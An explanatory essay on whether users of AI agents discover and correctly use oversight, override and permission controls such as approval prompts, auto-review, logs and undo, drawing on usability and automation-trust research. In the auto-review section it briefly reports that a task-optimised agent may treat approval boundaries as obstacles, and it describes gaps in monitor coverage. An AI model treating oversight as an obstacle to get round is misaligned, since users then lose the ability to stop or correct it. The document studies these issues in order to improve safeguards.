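# How users find the oversight, override and permission controls in AI tools, and how this bears on over-trust

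## The controls and what it takes to discover them

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model, a program trained to produce text, uses tools to do things such as read and write files, send email, operate a browser or run commands on a computer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that perceives its environment, reasons with some degree of autonomy and acts towards goals the user has specified. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) emphasises the components, a language model joined to ordinary software that carries out its calls. A chatbot's mistake leaves the user with a bad answer, but an agent that misjudges a task may have moved files or sent a message before the user finds out. Makers therefore supply controls for watching, limiting, stopping and undoing an agent's work. These controls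 usually help only users who find them and understand them correctly, and many users do neither.

The three families of controls are oversight, override and permission. Oversight controls let the user see or review what the agent is doing or has done. Examples include a log of actions, a list of changed files, and a line at the edge of the screen that names the current setting. Override controls, such as a stop button or an undo command, let the user stop, correct or reverse an action.

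Permission controls set what the agent may do or access, and they are the most varied family. A permission mode sets how often the tool must request approval before it acts, for a whole session. A standing rule sets one type of action, such as deleting files, to "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance. An approval prompt lets the user allow or deny a single action while the tool is working. The family also includes switches for connecting an email or storage account, letting the tool remember earlier conversations, and letting the company use the user's data.

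The approval prompt is hard to classify as an oversight, override or permission control because it both shows the user a pending action and lets the user stop it. It counts here as a permission control because the user's answer grants or withholds permission.

Some permission controls are enforced limits, which software outside the model applies whatever the model decides. Others are typed instructions ("don't delete anything"), which work only if the model follows them. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the documentation for its coding agent Codex. The sandbox determines what the agent can technically reach, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. A user who knows of only one layer may easily mistake it for the other.

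### One task under three settings

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of 300 files. The agent plans to create subfolders, move the files into them and delete duplicates. One supposed duplicate is a later, edited version of a contract, saved under almost the same name as the original.

If the tool asks each time, it shows an approval prompt before every move and deletion, so the user doesn't have to discover the control. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a roughly similar Manual mode, which asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The prompts give the user a chance to save the contract, but they appear so often that the user may no longer be reading file names properly when the contract comes up at the 140th prompt.

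Under auto-review, a model other than the one doing the work decides whether an action may run. OpenAI says it separates the two roles because training has optimised the working agent to complete the task, so the agent may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The moves go ahead without a prompt. The reviewer may well stop the deletion, since Anthropic lists the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session among the actions its reviewer blocks by default. A blocked action then appears in a list where the user can still approve it. In Codex, however, OpenAI says that review does not run for routine actions the sandbox already allows, so a deletion inside a folder the agent may write to could go unexamined. Whether the contract is deleted then depends on which actions the maker chose to have reviewed, and nothing in a request to tidy a folder would lead the user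 to ask about that.

If the tool auto-approves, everything runs. The user comes back to a neat folder and a message saying the work is complete. The contract has been deleted, and it may not be in the recycle bin, which deletions by typed command generally bypass. Some auto-approve settings are narrower. Anthropic offers one that covers moves and deletions only inside the working folder, but it would still allow the contract to be deleted in this example. The user is left with a list of changes, if the tool keeps one, and an undo or a backup, if either exists.

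The model and the request can be identical in all three cases. Wang and colleagues, who studied 695 documented incidents, argue more generally that what a person can "know, see, stop, and undo" when an agent fails depends on how much the agent does between points of user involvement, and not only on the underlying model. A tool that asks each time shows the user the control, so discovery matters most with tools that rarely interrupt. When a tool auto-approves actions, users have to look for the remaining controls themselves and have less occasion to do so.

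### Discovering, finding and learning

Designers have used the word "discoverability" loosely. Don Norman, the design theorist who popularised it, defined it as whether users can work out what actions are possible, where to perform them and how, which are three separate questions. *Investigating the Influence of Visual Signifiers* (Mackamul, 2023), a doctoral thesis on touch interfaces, reviews the competing usages and argues for keeping them apart.

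Discoverability here means how likely users are to learn that a control exists without being told to look for it. Findability means how easily users can locate a control they already know or suspect exists. Learnability means how easily users can operate a control successfully once they have found it, both on the first attempt and with practice.

In the tidied folder example, a user who never considers that the agent's changes might be reversible has a discoverability problem. A user who feels sure there is an undo but opens four menus without finding it has a findability problem. A third user opens the undo panel but cannot tell whether it restores deleted files or only returns moved files to their original places. The difference matters because moving the button to a better menu would help the second user but do little for the other two.

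Mackamul defines discoverability a little more widely, requiring the user both to perceive a function and to recognise it for what it is. The narrower sense is more useful for AI tools because users can be aware of a control for a long time without understanding it. Someone might see the words "auto mode on" at the bottom of a window every day for months without realising that a model, not a person, now reviews the commands.

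What the user has to discover also varies. *Clarifying and differentiating discoverability* (Mackamul, Casiez and Malacria, 2024) distinguishes between discovering a whole system, a feature within it, and an interaction, meaning an input such as a gesture or key press. Most oversight and permission controls are features, but some also require the user to discover an interaction. For example, if a keyboard shortcut switches the permission mode, the user has to learn both that modes exist and which keys switch them.

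One argument against making every feature discoverable is that no feature stands out when all of them are made prominent. Scott Berkun, a writer on design whose essay Mackamul discusses, concludes that designers should rank features by how many people use them and how often. An undo for agent actions would rank low, since most users will seldom want it. But Berkun makes an exception for safety and emergency features, which people hope never to need but must be able to find at once. Low use can also be a poor reason to make a feature harder to find because, as Mackamul points out, a feature may have few users only because few people know it exists.

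### From existence to effect

A control that depends on the user needs more than discovery to protect anyone. Six conditions must hold: the control exists in the tool, the user knows of it, finds it, understands it and uses it in time, and the control works. Mackamul's timeline of first interactions is a precedent for the middle of this chain. It runs from a trigger through encounter, perception and comprehension to conscious and then successful use. The chain here adds existence at the start, and timeliness and effect at the end, because an agent does not wait for the user. For example, a working stop button does not help if the user presses it after the last file is gone.

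Losses compound at each step of the chain. The figures below are invented for illustration. They start with users whose tool has the control and are based on the simplifying assumption that everyone who understands it uses it in time.

| Link | Share who pass, of those who got this far | Share left, of all who started |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of the control | 50% | 50% |
| Finds it | 80% | 40% |
| Understands it | 70% | 28% |
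| Uses it in time | 100% (assumed) | 28% |
| The control works | 90% | about 25% |

Multiplying the links gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252, so about three in four users go unprotected even though no single link looks disastrous. If only 60% of those who understood the control used it in time, the result would fall to about 15%. The calculation is valid even if the links are not independent, because each percentage applies only to the people who passed the previous link.

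Raising the control's reliability from 90% to 100% would lift the result from 25% to 28%, while telling every user that the control exists would double it to about 50% if the later percentages stayed the same. But users who learn of a control only from a notice might find or understand it less often, because they could be less interested or less skilled than those who came across it on their own. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to multiply the share of users who know of a control in a survey of one product by the share who find it in an experiment on another, as if both described the same people.

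Users drop off at different steps with different controls. An approval prompt appears on the screen, so users find it almost automatically, and the losses come later, in understanding and use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. Every tester saw the approval prompt, but only 13.6% refused the command. The exact rate may not carry over to daily work, since the testers were not working on their own projects and the company published the figure in a post promoting auto-review as the alternative.

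At the other extreme, an enforced limit that is on from the start can protect a user who has never heard of it, because it only has to exist and take effect. The links that depend on the user are no longer needed. Auto-review that is on by default has the same advantage, to the extent that the reviewing model judges correctly. Discovery matters again when the user wants to tighten such a protection or has switched it off without realising.

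### Over-trust, under-use and misuse

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its actual reliability warrants, so heavy reliance on a tool that seldom errs need not be over-trust. Under-use means leaving unused a control that would have served the user's own aims. A person who knows about approval prompts and turns them off for a folder of scrap files may have made a sensible choice, which would not be under-use. Misuse means using a control in a way that defeats its purpose or grants more than the user meant to grant. Examples include clicking "allow" without reading and setting a standing rule that is broader than the user realizes. Anthropic notes that a rule allowing any command to the Python interpreter is in practice about as broad as a rule allowing every command.

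Under-use and misuse refer here to controls, but research on automation applies similar words to the automation itself. Wang and colleagues summarise that research as saying that "misuse and disuse" follow when reliance goes wrong, with misuse meaning too much reliance on the machine and disuse too little. The two usages can be confusing together, since a user who lets an agent run unchecked and never opens its log under-uses a control but may also be misusing the automation in the older sense.

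Users who trust an agent too much have little reason to look for its log, and users who never see the log miss errors that might have lowered their trust. Either could come first, so a correlation between over-trust and not finding the log would not show which led to the other. Finding a control might also raise trust too far, if merely seeing it reassures people. Michael and Roesner raise a similar concern when they write that frequent approval requests can create the appearance of control while users' actual control shrinks.

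### What each kind of evidence can observe

Theories of attention and habit predict where users will drop out, mostly at knowing and using, but don't measure how many do. Experiments on hidden features in ordinary software can observe knowing and finding, provided the experimenters don't tell participants what there is to find. In *Touching Data*, Sadana, Agnihotri and Stasko (2018) gave participants no training on the two tablet applications they compared, on the grounds that people who install an app seldom get any. By contrast, Mackamul describes a study of pressure-sensitive text selection in which participants knew beforehand that the screen could sense force, so the test came closer to measuring findability.

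Experiments in which people approve or refuse an agent's actions measure whether they understand a control and use it in time, usually with the control already in view. Usage records show what people did with a control, but they don't distinguish users who chose not to use it from users who had never heard of it. Surveys and interviews can measure what people know and believe about controls, but a question that names a control tells the respondent that it exists.

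Product inspections can show whether a control exists and whether it works as labelled. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one, they found no way to set permissions for its remote browser. Another had a setting labelled "Needs approval", but the tool sometimes approved an action without asking the user. Incident reports describe cases where oversight failed, but often leave unclear at which step. Wang and colleagues found that these reports seldom document approval requirements consistently enough for more detailed coding. Because the reports cover only failures, they also can't show how often someone stopped a tool in time.

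## Theories of why users do not look for controls

Long before AI agents existed, researchers who studied computers, industrial plants and online security had explained why people do not examine controls. Some explanations stress what the screen shows, some what the user is trying to do, and some what the user believes about the machine. All three may apply to the same user, but they point to different remedies.

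### What the screen suggests

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes using a machine as crossing two gaps. The gulf of execution lies between what the user wants and the actions the machine accepts. The user crosses it by forming an intention, working out a sequence of actions and carrying them out. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and what the user needs to know. The user crosses it by perceiving the machine's state, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal.

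When users do not look for override controls, it is usually because they never form the intention to use one. Wanting a tidy folder, for example, does not lead a user to the undo panel, because an undo command does not help tidy the folder. Norman argued that visible items help here by reminding users of what is possible. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) distinguishes an affordance, which is a possible action, from a signifier, which is a perceptible sign of that action. An agent that can restore deleted files but shows no sign of it has the affordance without the signifier. Norman's account implies that even skilled and careful users will miss such a control.

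Feedback can also fail. Norman's refrigerator had two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", which affected each other. The temperature took 24 hours to settle after any change, and by then he could no longer connect the result with what he had done. A standing rule in an AI tool can have the same defect. Someone who allows a type of command in March and loses a file to such a command in May is unlikely to trace the loss to the rule.

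Like Berkun, who warned against making every feature prominent, Norman noted that extra information can distract people while they are choosing what to do. He also described a couple in England whose washer-dryer was covered in symbols. The wife, a physician, had memorised one setting and tried to ignore the rest, and the husband, an engineering psychologist, refused to go near the machine. Similarly, a user who sees a long page of permission switches may well settle on one mode that seems to work and stop reading.

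### Getting on with the task

John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson emphasized motive. In *Paradox of the Active User* (1987), they argued that people come to a computer to produce something, so they start at once and skip the manual, even when an hour of learning would save them many hours later. They called this the production bias. They also described an assimilation bias, the habit of interpreting a new system through what one already knows. The paradox is that the wish to get work done brings people to the tool but also keeps them from learning to use it well.

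Agents probably make both biases worse. Someone who has half learned a word processor still runs into its limits while typing, but someone who delegates a task to an agent can receive a finished result without learning anything about the tool. The assimilation bias could also lead users to assume that an agent's undo works like a word processor's. They would then see no reason to look for a backup, and would discover only after losing a file that the agent's undo does not cover deleted files. On this account, people look for a control when something blocks their work, which is usually too late to reverse a bad deletion.

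Practice makes users faster with the methods they already use, but it doesn't necessarily teach them what other functions exist. Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2014) distinguished between these two kinds of improvement in a review of research on how novices become experts. Yan, Head and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Mentor*, summarise earlier research in which even experienced spreadsheet professionals tended to stay with basic arithmetic and manual cell references. They cite deep menus, unfamiliar terms and a lack of guidance as reasons, and add that users often fail to notice that their way of working is inefficient. An assistant that only responds to questions is therefore of little help, because these users don't know they have something to ask about.

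Yan and colleagues say that watching a more experienced colleague is among the best remedies, though people rarely get the chance. It may work less well for safety controls. A colleague who sees someone repeating the same find-and-replace step can suggest a formula, but cannot see that someone has left a log unread. Users also have less reason to learn an undo command, which may help them once in two years, than a faster method, which helps them every day.

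### When looking is worth the trouble

Not looking for controls can also be the right choice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, disputed the common view that people ignore security advice out of laziness or ignorance. Following the advice takes daily effort from everyone who does so, but benefits only the few whom an attack would otherwise have harmed. His clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudulent site imitates a real one to collect passwords. Herley took an estimate that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, the loss is about 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long.

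Herley's general condition is that advice does more harm than good unless its cost is below Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of harm and H is the size of the harm. The decision to look for a control can take the same form. A search helps only if a harmful action would otherwise have happened and the search turns up something that prevents or reverses it. A user should therefore search if

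p × L × q > c

where p is the perceived chance of a harmful action, L the loss it would cause, q the chance of finding a control that works, and c the cost of searching. Suppose that L is $500, q is 0.5 and c is $5. At $14.50 an hour, the value Herley put on users' time (twice the US minimum wage), $5 buys about twenty minutes of looking. The invented percentages given earlier for finding, understanding and effect multiply to about the same q.

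| What the user believes | p | q | Expected benefit | Less the $5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is fairly likely | 5% | 0.5 | $12.50 | +$7.50 |
| Harm is unlikely | 1% | 0.5 | $2.50 | −$2.50 |
| Harm is fairly likely, but a working control is not | 5% | 0.1 | $2.50 | −$2.50 |
| Harm is unlikely in any one task, but three tasks lie ahead | 1% per task | 0.5 | $7.50 | +$2.50 |

With the first set of values, searching is worthwhile once p exceeds 2%. A user who over-trusts the tool might believe p is 1% when it is actually 5%. That user does not search, and gives up an expected $7.50. If p were 1%, not searching would be sensible and would not count as under-use, so an observer cannot recognise over-trust from the behaviour alone.

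The user in the third row judges the danger correctly but doubts that the tool has a control worth finding. Evidence about the agent's error rate would not persuade this user to look for one, but a visible undo button might. The last row expresses Carroll and Rosson's paradox in monetary terms. A user who weighs each task separately never finds the search worthwhile, even though it would pay for itself over three tasks if using the control cost nothing more.

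Herley thought that users generally judge risk better than the experts who advise them, because experts tend to describe the worst case while users respond to what usually happens. He found no evidence that a certificate warning, the browser's notice that it cannot verify a site's identity, had ever saved anyone from harm. His argument is weaker for AI agents, because internet users had lived with certificate warnings for years, while someone in their first week with an agent has almost no experience from which to estimate the probability of harm, p. Banks also repaid most of the losses from online fraud, which reduced the individual's loss, L, but there is no equally obvious party to replace a contract that an agent deletes.

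The inequality describes only users who have thought of searching. Many users have never formed any view of q because it hasn't occurred to them that a control might exist. The inequality also omits harm to other people, since L covers only the user's own loss. Wang and colleagues found incidents with highly autonomous agents in which the harm reached people who had never used the agent. A search can therefore be worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted, even if it isn't worth the effort for the user alone.

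### Trust in machines that usually work

The perceived p depends heavily on trust, which automation researchers had studied for decades in settings such as cockpits and control rooms. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do, not simply for more trust.

Lee and See also asked how finely trust distinguishes one part of a system from another. An agent may move files almost without error and still be poor at telling a duplicate from a later draft. A user who has watched 200 correct moves and trusts the agent just as much to delete duplicates is overestimating its reliability at the step that matters, even if they have a fair idea of its average reliability. Overall accuracy figures would not correct this mistake, and might encourage it.

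*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, uses "misuse" and "disuse" in their older sense, to describe what people do with the automation itself. Frequent false alarms are a standard cause of disuse, since people learn to ignore or switch off a warning that is nearly always wrong. Approval prompts carry the same risk, because almost all the actions they cover are harmless. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for cases in which designers and managers automate a function without regard to its effect on the people who have to work with it. This term places some of the responsibility for bad reliance on people other than the user.

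Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why supervision fails even when everyone means well. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and operators who seldom do the work by hand lose the skill they would need in an emergency. A more reliable machine therefore leaves its supervisor less fit to step in. Norman similarly thought that "overautomation" turns the user into a passive observer.

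Bainbridge's argument implies that cutting harmful actions from one in twenty to one in a thousand also removes most of the occasions on which a user would have looked for the log or the stop button. Wang and colleagues report incidents in which supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected. They also point out that research on supervisory control dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, while the user of an agent is often untrained and delegates open-ended tasks in ordinary language. Training was one of Bainbridge's remedies, but makers of consumer software can rarely count on it. Research on supervisory control also covers mode confusion, in which pilots and drivers lose track of what the automation is set to do.

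### How trust and ignorance sustain each other

Over-trust can cause users to leave the log unread, and an unread log can cause over-trust. Suppose, as a rough example, that an agent takes a harmful action in 5% of tasks, and that a user who never opens the log notices only one in five of them. The user sees harm in 1% of tasks and so forms the same mistaken belief as in the over-trust case, without being careless or naive about the evidence. By the inequality, searching for the log is not worth the effort at 1%, so the user leaves it unopened and will probably miss the next harmful action too.

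If harmful actions occur independently, then after twenty tasks about 64% of such users will have had at least one, but only about 18% will have noticed any. Suppose another user of the same agent came across the log early on by chance and catches four in five harmful actions. This user estimates p at 4% and the benefit of looking for an undo or a stricter permission mode at $10, twice the cost. The two users may have started with the same trust in the agent, and their estimates differ because one of them found the log.

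Distrust can sustain itself in a similar way. Lee and See observed that people who do not rely on a system learn little about what it can do, so their trust has no chance to grow. A user who finally notices one large loss from an agent might therefore abandon it, even for tasks it does well.

If users don't look for controls mainly because they trust the tool too much, accurate figures on its errors should lead them to the controls. If they trust it too much mainly because they don't see its errors, a log that opens automatically after each task will help more than figures. To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher would have to change either trust or the visibility of errors and measure the other, for instance by showing the log to a random half of users. Experiments have begun to measure how having a control changes trust.

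### Defaults or user-operated controls

Several of these writers would object to relying heavily on controls that users must find and operate. Norman served on a committee that examined the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The committee concluded that the control rooms were so badly designed that error was inevitable, although the accident had first been blamed on the operators. An AI tool with a well-hidden safety setting invites the same mistake, because after a loss the maker can blame the user for not changing the setting, even though the user was the person least able to prevent the harm.

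Leaving users to find a safety setting also shifts work onto them. Herley calculated that an hour from each of the 180 million adults then online in the United States was worth $2.6 billion, and complained that people who write security advice treat that time as free. He accepted that much of the advice is sound, but the demands add up, and users with no effort to spare can take on a new precaution only by dropping an old one. If a million people each spend $5 worth of time looking for the same safety setting, they spend $5 million worth of time on something the maker could have switched on once for everyone. A safe default also protects users who trust the tool too much to look for the setting, even when looking would be worth their time.

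No single default suits everyone. A programmer who runs an agent on a disposable copy of a project has an L close to zero, so every prompt is only a nuisance. A solicitor who runs the same agent on client files may have an L far above $500. The maker usually cannot tell which of them is using the agent. Norman observed that users differ in knowledge, skills and needs, and that even one user's needs can conflict between stages of a task. Wang and colleagues conclude from their incidents that people need controls between full delegation and full manual work, which a default alone cannot supply.

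Strict defaults also cause problems, as the 140th prompt in the folder example shows. Herley recommended making the burden of a precaution proportional to how often the harm occurs and, where possible, placing it on the people at risk. For an agent, that would suggest letting reversible actions run and holding back only irreversible ones.

Defaults seem most justified where harm is rare and severe, because users will neither look for controls nor learn from experience in those cases. User-operated controls are more valuable where the stakes vary widely and users know their own stakes better than the maker does. Most agents face both situations, so the practical dispute is over what the default should be and how easily users can change it. That depends largely on how many users ever change a default, which can be measured from usage records.

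### What the theories leave open

None of these accounts includes an estimate of how large its effect is. Norman called his theory approximate, and Herley complained that security researchers did not know how often most attacks succeed. Anyone who tries to estimate p for a particular agent and kind of task faces the same shortage of data.

A successful remedy also does not show which theory was right. If a designer moves the undo button to where users can see it and more people use it, Norman would credit the visible cue, Carroll and Rosson the smaller interruption to the work, and Herley the reduced effort. Telling users the true error rate is a better test, because it should increase searching only among those who had underestimated that rate.

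Small numerical differences can also reverse a conclusion. In the example of the unread log, users noticed one harmful action in five, too few to correct their mistaken trust. If they had noticed half, they would have put p at 2.5% and the benefit of searching at $6.25, which is more than the $5 cost, so they would have searched.

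## Experiments on finding hidden controls in ordinary software

Experiments on tablets and phones provide some of the numbers that the theories lack. Most concern everyday functions such as sorting a chart or deleting a message, though one includes an undo button. Related studies deal with privacy settings.

### A menu and a gesture for the same job

Some programs offer both a visible menu and an invisible gesture for the same function, so researchers can compare how many people in the same group find each. Sadana and colleagues tested two charting apps for tablets, their own prototype, Tangere, and a commercial product, Vizable. Vizable has several of these pairs. The 16 participants were computer science graduate students who had used data visualisation software before. They explored each app on their own for a few minutes and then had 20 minutes to answer 12 questions about sales figures.

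| Function in Vizable | Found the menu | Found the gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Change how the figures are aggregated | 14 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Change which attribute the chart shows | 14 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Filter the data | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Add a column | 5 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

The gap is widest for aggregation, such as choosing between a total and an average. Users do this by swiping down on a column header, but nothing on the screen suggests where or in which direction to swipe. There is hardly any gap for filtering, perhaps because tapping and swiping are the first things people try in an unfamiliar tablet app. The table may also overstate the effect of visibility, because participants who had found the menu had little reason to keep looking for the gesture.

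Across the 17 Vizable features that Sadana and colleagues list, an average of 12 participants found each feature with a visual cue, compared with about 6 for each feature without one. Participants still missed some features that had cues. Only five found the menu for adding a column, all after the questions had begun, and nobody found Tangere's visibly marked preview of the graph for an axis.

Vizable's undo button had a visual cue too, and 10 of the 16 participants found it, nine while exploring and only one while answering questions. The researchers counted a feature as discovered only if a participant consciously acknowledged it or used it again, so someone who saw and recognised the button but never needed it could count as having missed it. But the researchers had picked students who already knew similar programs, and the general public might well do worse.

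### Expectations carried over from other programs

Half the students used Tangere first and half used Vizable first, and the order seems to have affected what they found. Of the 8 participants who used Vizable first, only 1 to 3 found each of four features in it, compared with 4 to 7 of the 8 who used it second. One of these features was swiping away a filter badge, a small label showing that a filter is on. One participant found it when Vizable came first, and five did when it came second. Tangere's badges respond to taps and swipes, so people who had just used Tangere tried the same gestures on Vizable.

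Experience with one tool could also make people less likely to find a feature in another. All eight participants who started with Tangere discovered that they could select items by tapping them, but only five of the eight who used Vizable first did. Vizable's bar chart does not allow selection, and the other three had apparently stopped expecting it.

These comparisons are suggestive at best. Sadana and colleagues listed only the features whose counts differed by at least three, which favours large differences. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, a difference as large as 3 of 8 against 7 of 8 would occur about 12% of the time if order had no effect. The four Vizable differences all point the same way, which somewhat supports the explanation, but they are not independent because the same 16 people produced all of them.

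People may also find a control because it resembles a familiar one, then misunderstand what it does. Vizable's designers made the pinch gesture add columns to a bar chart, though nearly every tablet user knows it as a way to zoom. One participant described the feature as zooming in and out, and complained that it sometimes produced unwanted columns. Others confused the filtering panel with the panel for changing attributes because both slid in at the same place, looked alike and held the same list.

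### Swipe-revealed controls on phones

Phones hide many controls beyond the edge of the screen or under list items, and users must swipe to reveal them. Pong and Malacria (2019), in *Awareness, Usage and Discovery of Swipe-revealed Hidden Widgets in iOS*, studied how many iPhone users know about these controls. In the laboratory, they asked 28 daily iPhone users to carry out nine operations, such as turning on Wi-Fi or deleting an email, and kept asking for another way to do each one until the participant ran out. At the end, they showed each participant the unused methods and asked whether these were familiar.

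On average, participants knew 67.1% of the swipe controls and 70.7% of the visible alternatives, so invisibility alone did not keep experienced users from finding the swipe controls. The 67.1% includes 56.0% that participants used when asked to perform the operations and about 11% that they only said afterwards they had known. Knowledge also varied widely between participants. One tried a swipe first in only one operation, while another did so in all nine.

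In an online survey of 144 iPhone users, Pong and Malacria found that awareness of swipes ranged from 95.1% for the one that leads to the Wi-Fi switch to 35.4% for the one that shows when a text message arrived, even though there was no other real way to see the exact time. Some who learned of the second swipe from the survey said they had never needed to know when a message arrived.

The respondents also said how they had discovered the swipe controls they knew. Exploring the interface accounted for 42.6% of the answers and accidental activation for 15.9%. Pong and Malacria warn that many respondents had probably learned the gestures years earlier and might be guessing. Also, only people who had found a control could say how they found it, so the 42.6% figure does not show that exploring usually works. Exploration could reveal a control to only one user in ten and still be the most common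 answer among those who know the control.

A control's position relative to the task affected whether people used it. Among respondents who knew the swipe for deleting an email, 39.5% ranked it as their preferred method, compared with 91.5% for the swipe that leads to the flashlight. Several explained that they delete an email right after reading it, when a button is visible and swiping would mean going back to the list. These figures measure preference, but position probably affects discovery too, since someone who never has a reason to swipe an email in the list is unlikely to find the gesture by accident.

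### Hints and the moment of need

If people miss controls because they can't see them, briefly showing the controls might help. Mackamul tried this with animations that play when an app opens. The hidden controls appeared at the sides of the screen and then slid out of view, so users could see that they existed and where they went.

She first tested whether people noticed the hints. Sixty participants each pressed an email icon, watched one version of the animation and described what they had seen. Many mentioned colours or movement, but only four explicitly mentioned the hidden controls. A second group of 33 then used an app with six small tasks, without being told that it contained hidden controls. Some saw an ordinary opening animation, and others saw one of two versions with hints that lasted three quarters of a second. The hints did not increase the share of people who found the controls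 or help them find the controls sooner.

The tasks had more effect. In the first four, participants drew pictures. A colour palette was hidden behind the right edge of the screen, and settings for line width were behind the left. The fourth drawing was of a French and a Belgian flag, which are hard to tell apart in a single colour. Most participants had found the palette by then, but seven of the 33 never opened either panel, and all seven said they hadn't known the panels were there.

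In the fifth task, participants could rate a statement by swiping it or by tapping it to open a pop-up window, which covered the text they were rating. Very few discovered the swipe. Mackamul removed the pop-up for the sixth task, and everyone discovered the swipe, usually after trying taps and long presses. Only three people in the whole experiment used a different swipe, an upward one that submitted a finished task, because a menu did the same job.

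One participant, who had found the rating swipe by accident, realised only afterwards what the animation had been for. Mackamul suggests that people may not understand a brief hint unless it appears when they need the control. That fits what happened in the fifth and sixth tasks. However, the experiment had only 33 people split across three versions, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the hints. Of the seven people who never opened a panel, two had seen no hint, four had seen one kind and one had seen the other.

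Stronger hints may work better. Mackamul describes research on public displays in which the most successful way to teach a gesture was to interrupt the running application and show the gesture on the full screen. This also interrupts people who already know the gesture or will never want it.

Participants could not finish the sixth task without the swipe, so they kept trying things until they found it. People can nearly always finish a task without opening a log, and they may not need an undo button to finish even if they lose a file. Experiments on functions that a task requires will therefore tend to overstate how often people find controls such as logs and undo buttons.

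### Labels and menu depth

A user who has noticed a control still has to work out what it does, and wording helps. Mackamul compared 36 designs meant to show that a phone button accepts more than a tap, such as a double tap or a long press. Explicit text conveyed the gesture very efficiently and required the least mental effort. For one design, which copied an arrow from a commercial drawing app, about half the respondents in an online survey did not think the intended long press was possible.

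Even text can be misunderstood, as when one participant took a text counter above a button as a warning not to touch it. Permanent signs did better than temporary ones, and signs beside the button did better than signs on it, probably in part because a finger or long nail covered the signs on the button. Participants had answered questions about the possible gestures beforehand, so the results show how well people understood the signs, not whether they would discover the gestures in daily use.

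Yan and colleagues note that a search box for commands fails when the user's words differ from the product's. Someone who types "undo" will not find a command called "restore checkpoint" unless the designers have linked the two. Even a good search box mainly helps users find commands they are already looking for.

The effect of menu depth is harder to separate from that of labels, because every extra level gives the user another label to interpret. Suppose 80% of users choose the right heading at each level and those who choose wrongly give up. Then 80% would find a setting one level down, 64% two levels down and about 51% three levels down. These figures are invented, and real users do go back and try again, but the example shows how a setting can become hard to find even when no single menu is especially confusing. An experiment on depth alone would have to keep the headings equally clear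 and move the same setting between levels.

*Demystifying hidden privacy settings in mobile apps* (2019) reports that apps have offered more privacy options over the years, but that some settings that were once easy to find have become harder to locate. It also reports that 82.16% of the hidden settings it identified leak the user's data by default. People who never find those settings therefore keep the less private option, even if they would have chosen differently. An update that moves a setting can also make it hard to find for users who had already learned where it was.

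### Suggestions from colleagues and programs

Respondents to Pong and Malacria's survey said they had learned few of the swipe controls they knew from other people. They credited a demonstration for 4.9% of these controls and remembered seeing somebody else use 3.1%. Pong and Malacria found this surprising because earlier work on keyboard shortcuts had found a large role for social contact. Part of the reason may be that people rarely get to watch a colleague at work. A swipe on a phone is also quick and partly covered by a hand, so a bystander may see the result without seeing the swipe.

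Yan and colleagues built a program that analyses a screen recording of someone's spreadsheet work and, once the task is over, suggests up to three better ways of doing it. In a study with 20 participants, users significantly preferred its suggestions to those of an assistant that responded only when asked. They also said the suggestions helped them notice inefficient steps.

Users' preferences are weaker evidence than discovery, which could be measured by whether people later used a suggested function without a reminder. Suggestions made after a task also suit some controls better than others. They can help with a spreadsheet formula, which the user can apply next week, but they come too late for a stop button, at least on that occasion. They may help with an undo command if the program can still restore what it changed.

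### When the question gives the control away

Many studies begin by asking participants to find a particular setting, which reveals that the setting exists. The results therefore measure how easily people can find a setting they already know about. This is useful to a company that wants to know whether customers can follow a help page, but it overestimates how many people would protect themselves unprompted.

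Milder prompts have a similar effect. Pong and Malacria never named the swipe controls during the laboratory tasks, but they implied that another method might exist by asking, "Do you know another way to enable WiFi?" In their survey, they showed respondents a video of each method before asking whether it was new to them, so some people may have said they knew a gesture because it looked like others they knew. Median awareness was 80.2% in the survey, compared with an average of 67.1% in the laboratory, and Pong and Malacria mention self-reporting as a possible reason for the difference.

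Researchers also cannot rely on people to say whether they would have found a control eventually. In the study of pressure-sensitive text selection that Mackamul describes, no participant discovered one of the functions, yet all of them said in interviews that they would have found it and understood it in time.

Studies can measure both whether users know a setting exists and how easily they can find it. Cohen's *Click Here for Confusion* describes research at the University of Southern California on social media settings, such as the one that controls who can see a user's list of friends. The researchers measured how hard people found it to locate each setting, how much privacy they wanted, and whether they had known that the options existed. With these measures, researchers can identify users who wanted more privacy but did not know they could have it.

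### A test that never mentions the control

In a discoverability test, researchers give people a task in which a control would help, without mentioning the control. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether users will discover the restore panel in a program that sorts files into folders. The invitation describes a study of office work. The researcher asks each participant to sort 60 documents with the program and then copy the final price from a particular contract into a form. In every session, the program replaces that contract with an older draft that has no price. Participants can use the restore panel to bring back the right version.

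The task uses a missing price because participants must notice the damage before they can want to repair it. If the program damaged a file that nobody opened, a low result might only mean that people had not seen the error. Participants also need a reason to care, since losing a stranger's contract does not affect them. Paying them a small amount for the correct price would help, as would forbidding them to ask the researcher for it.

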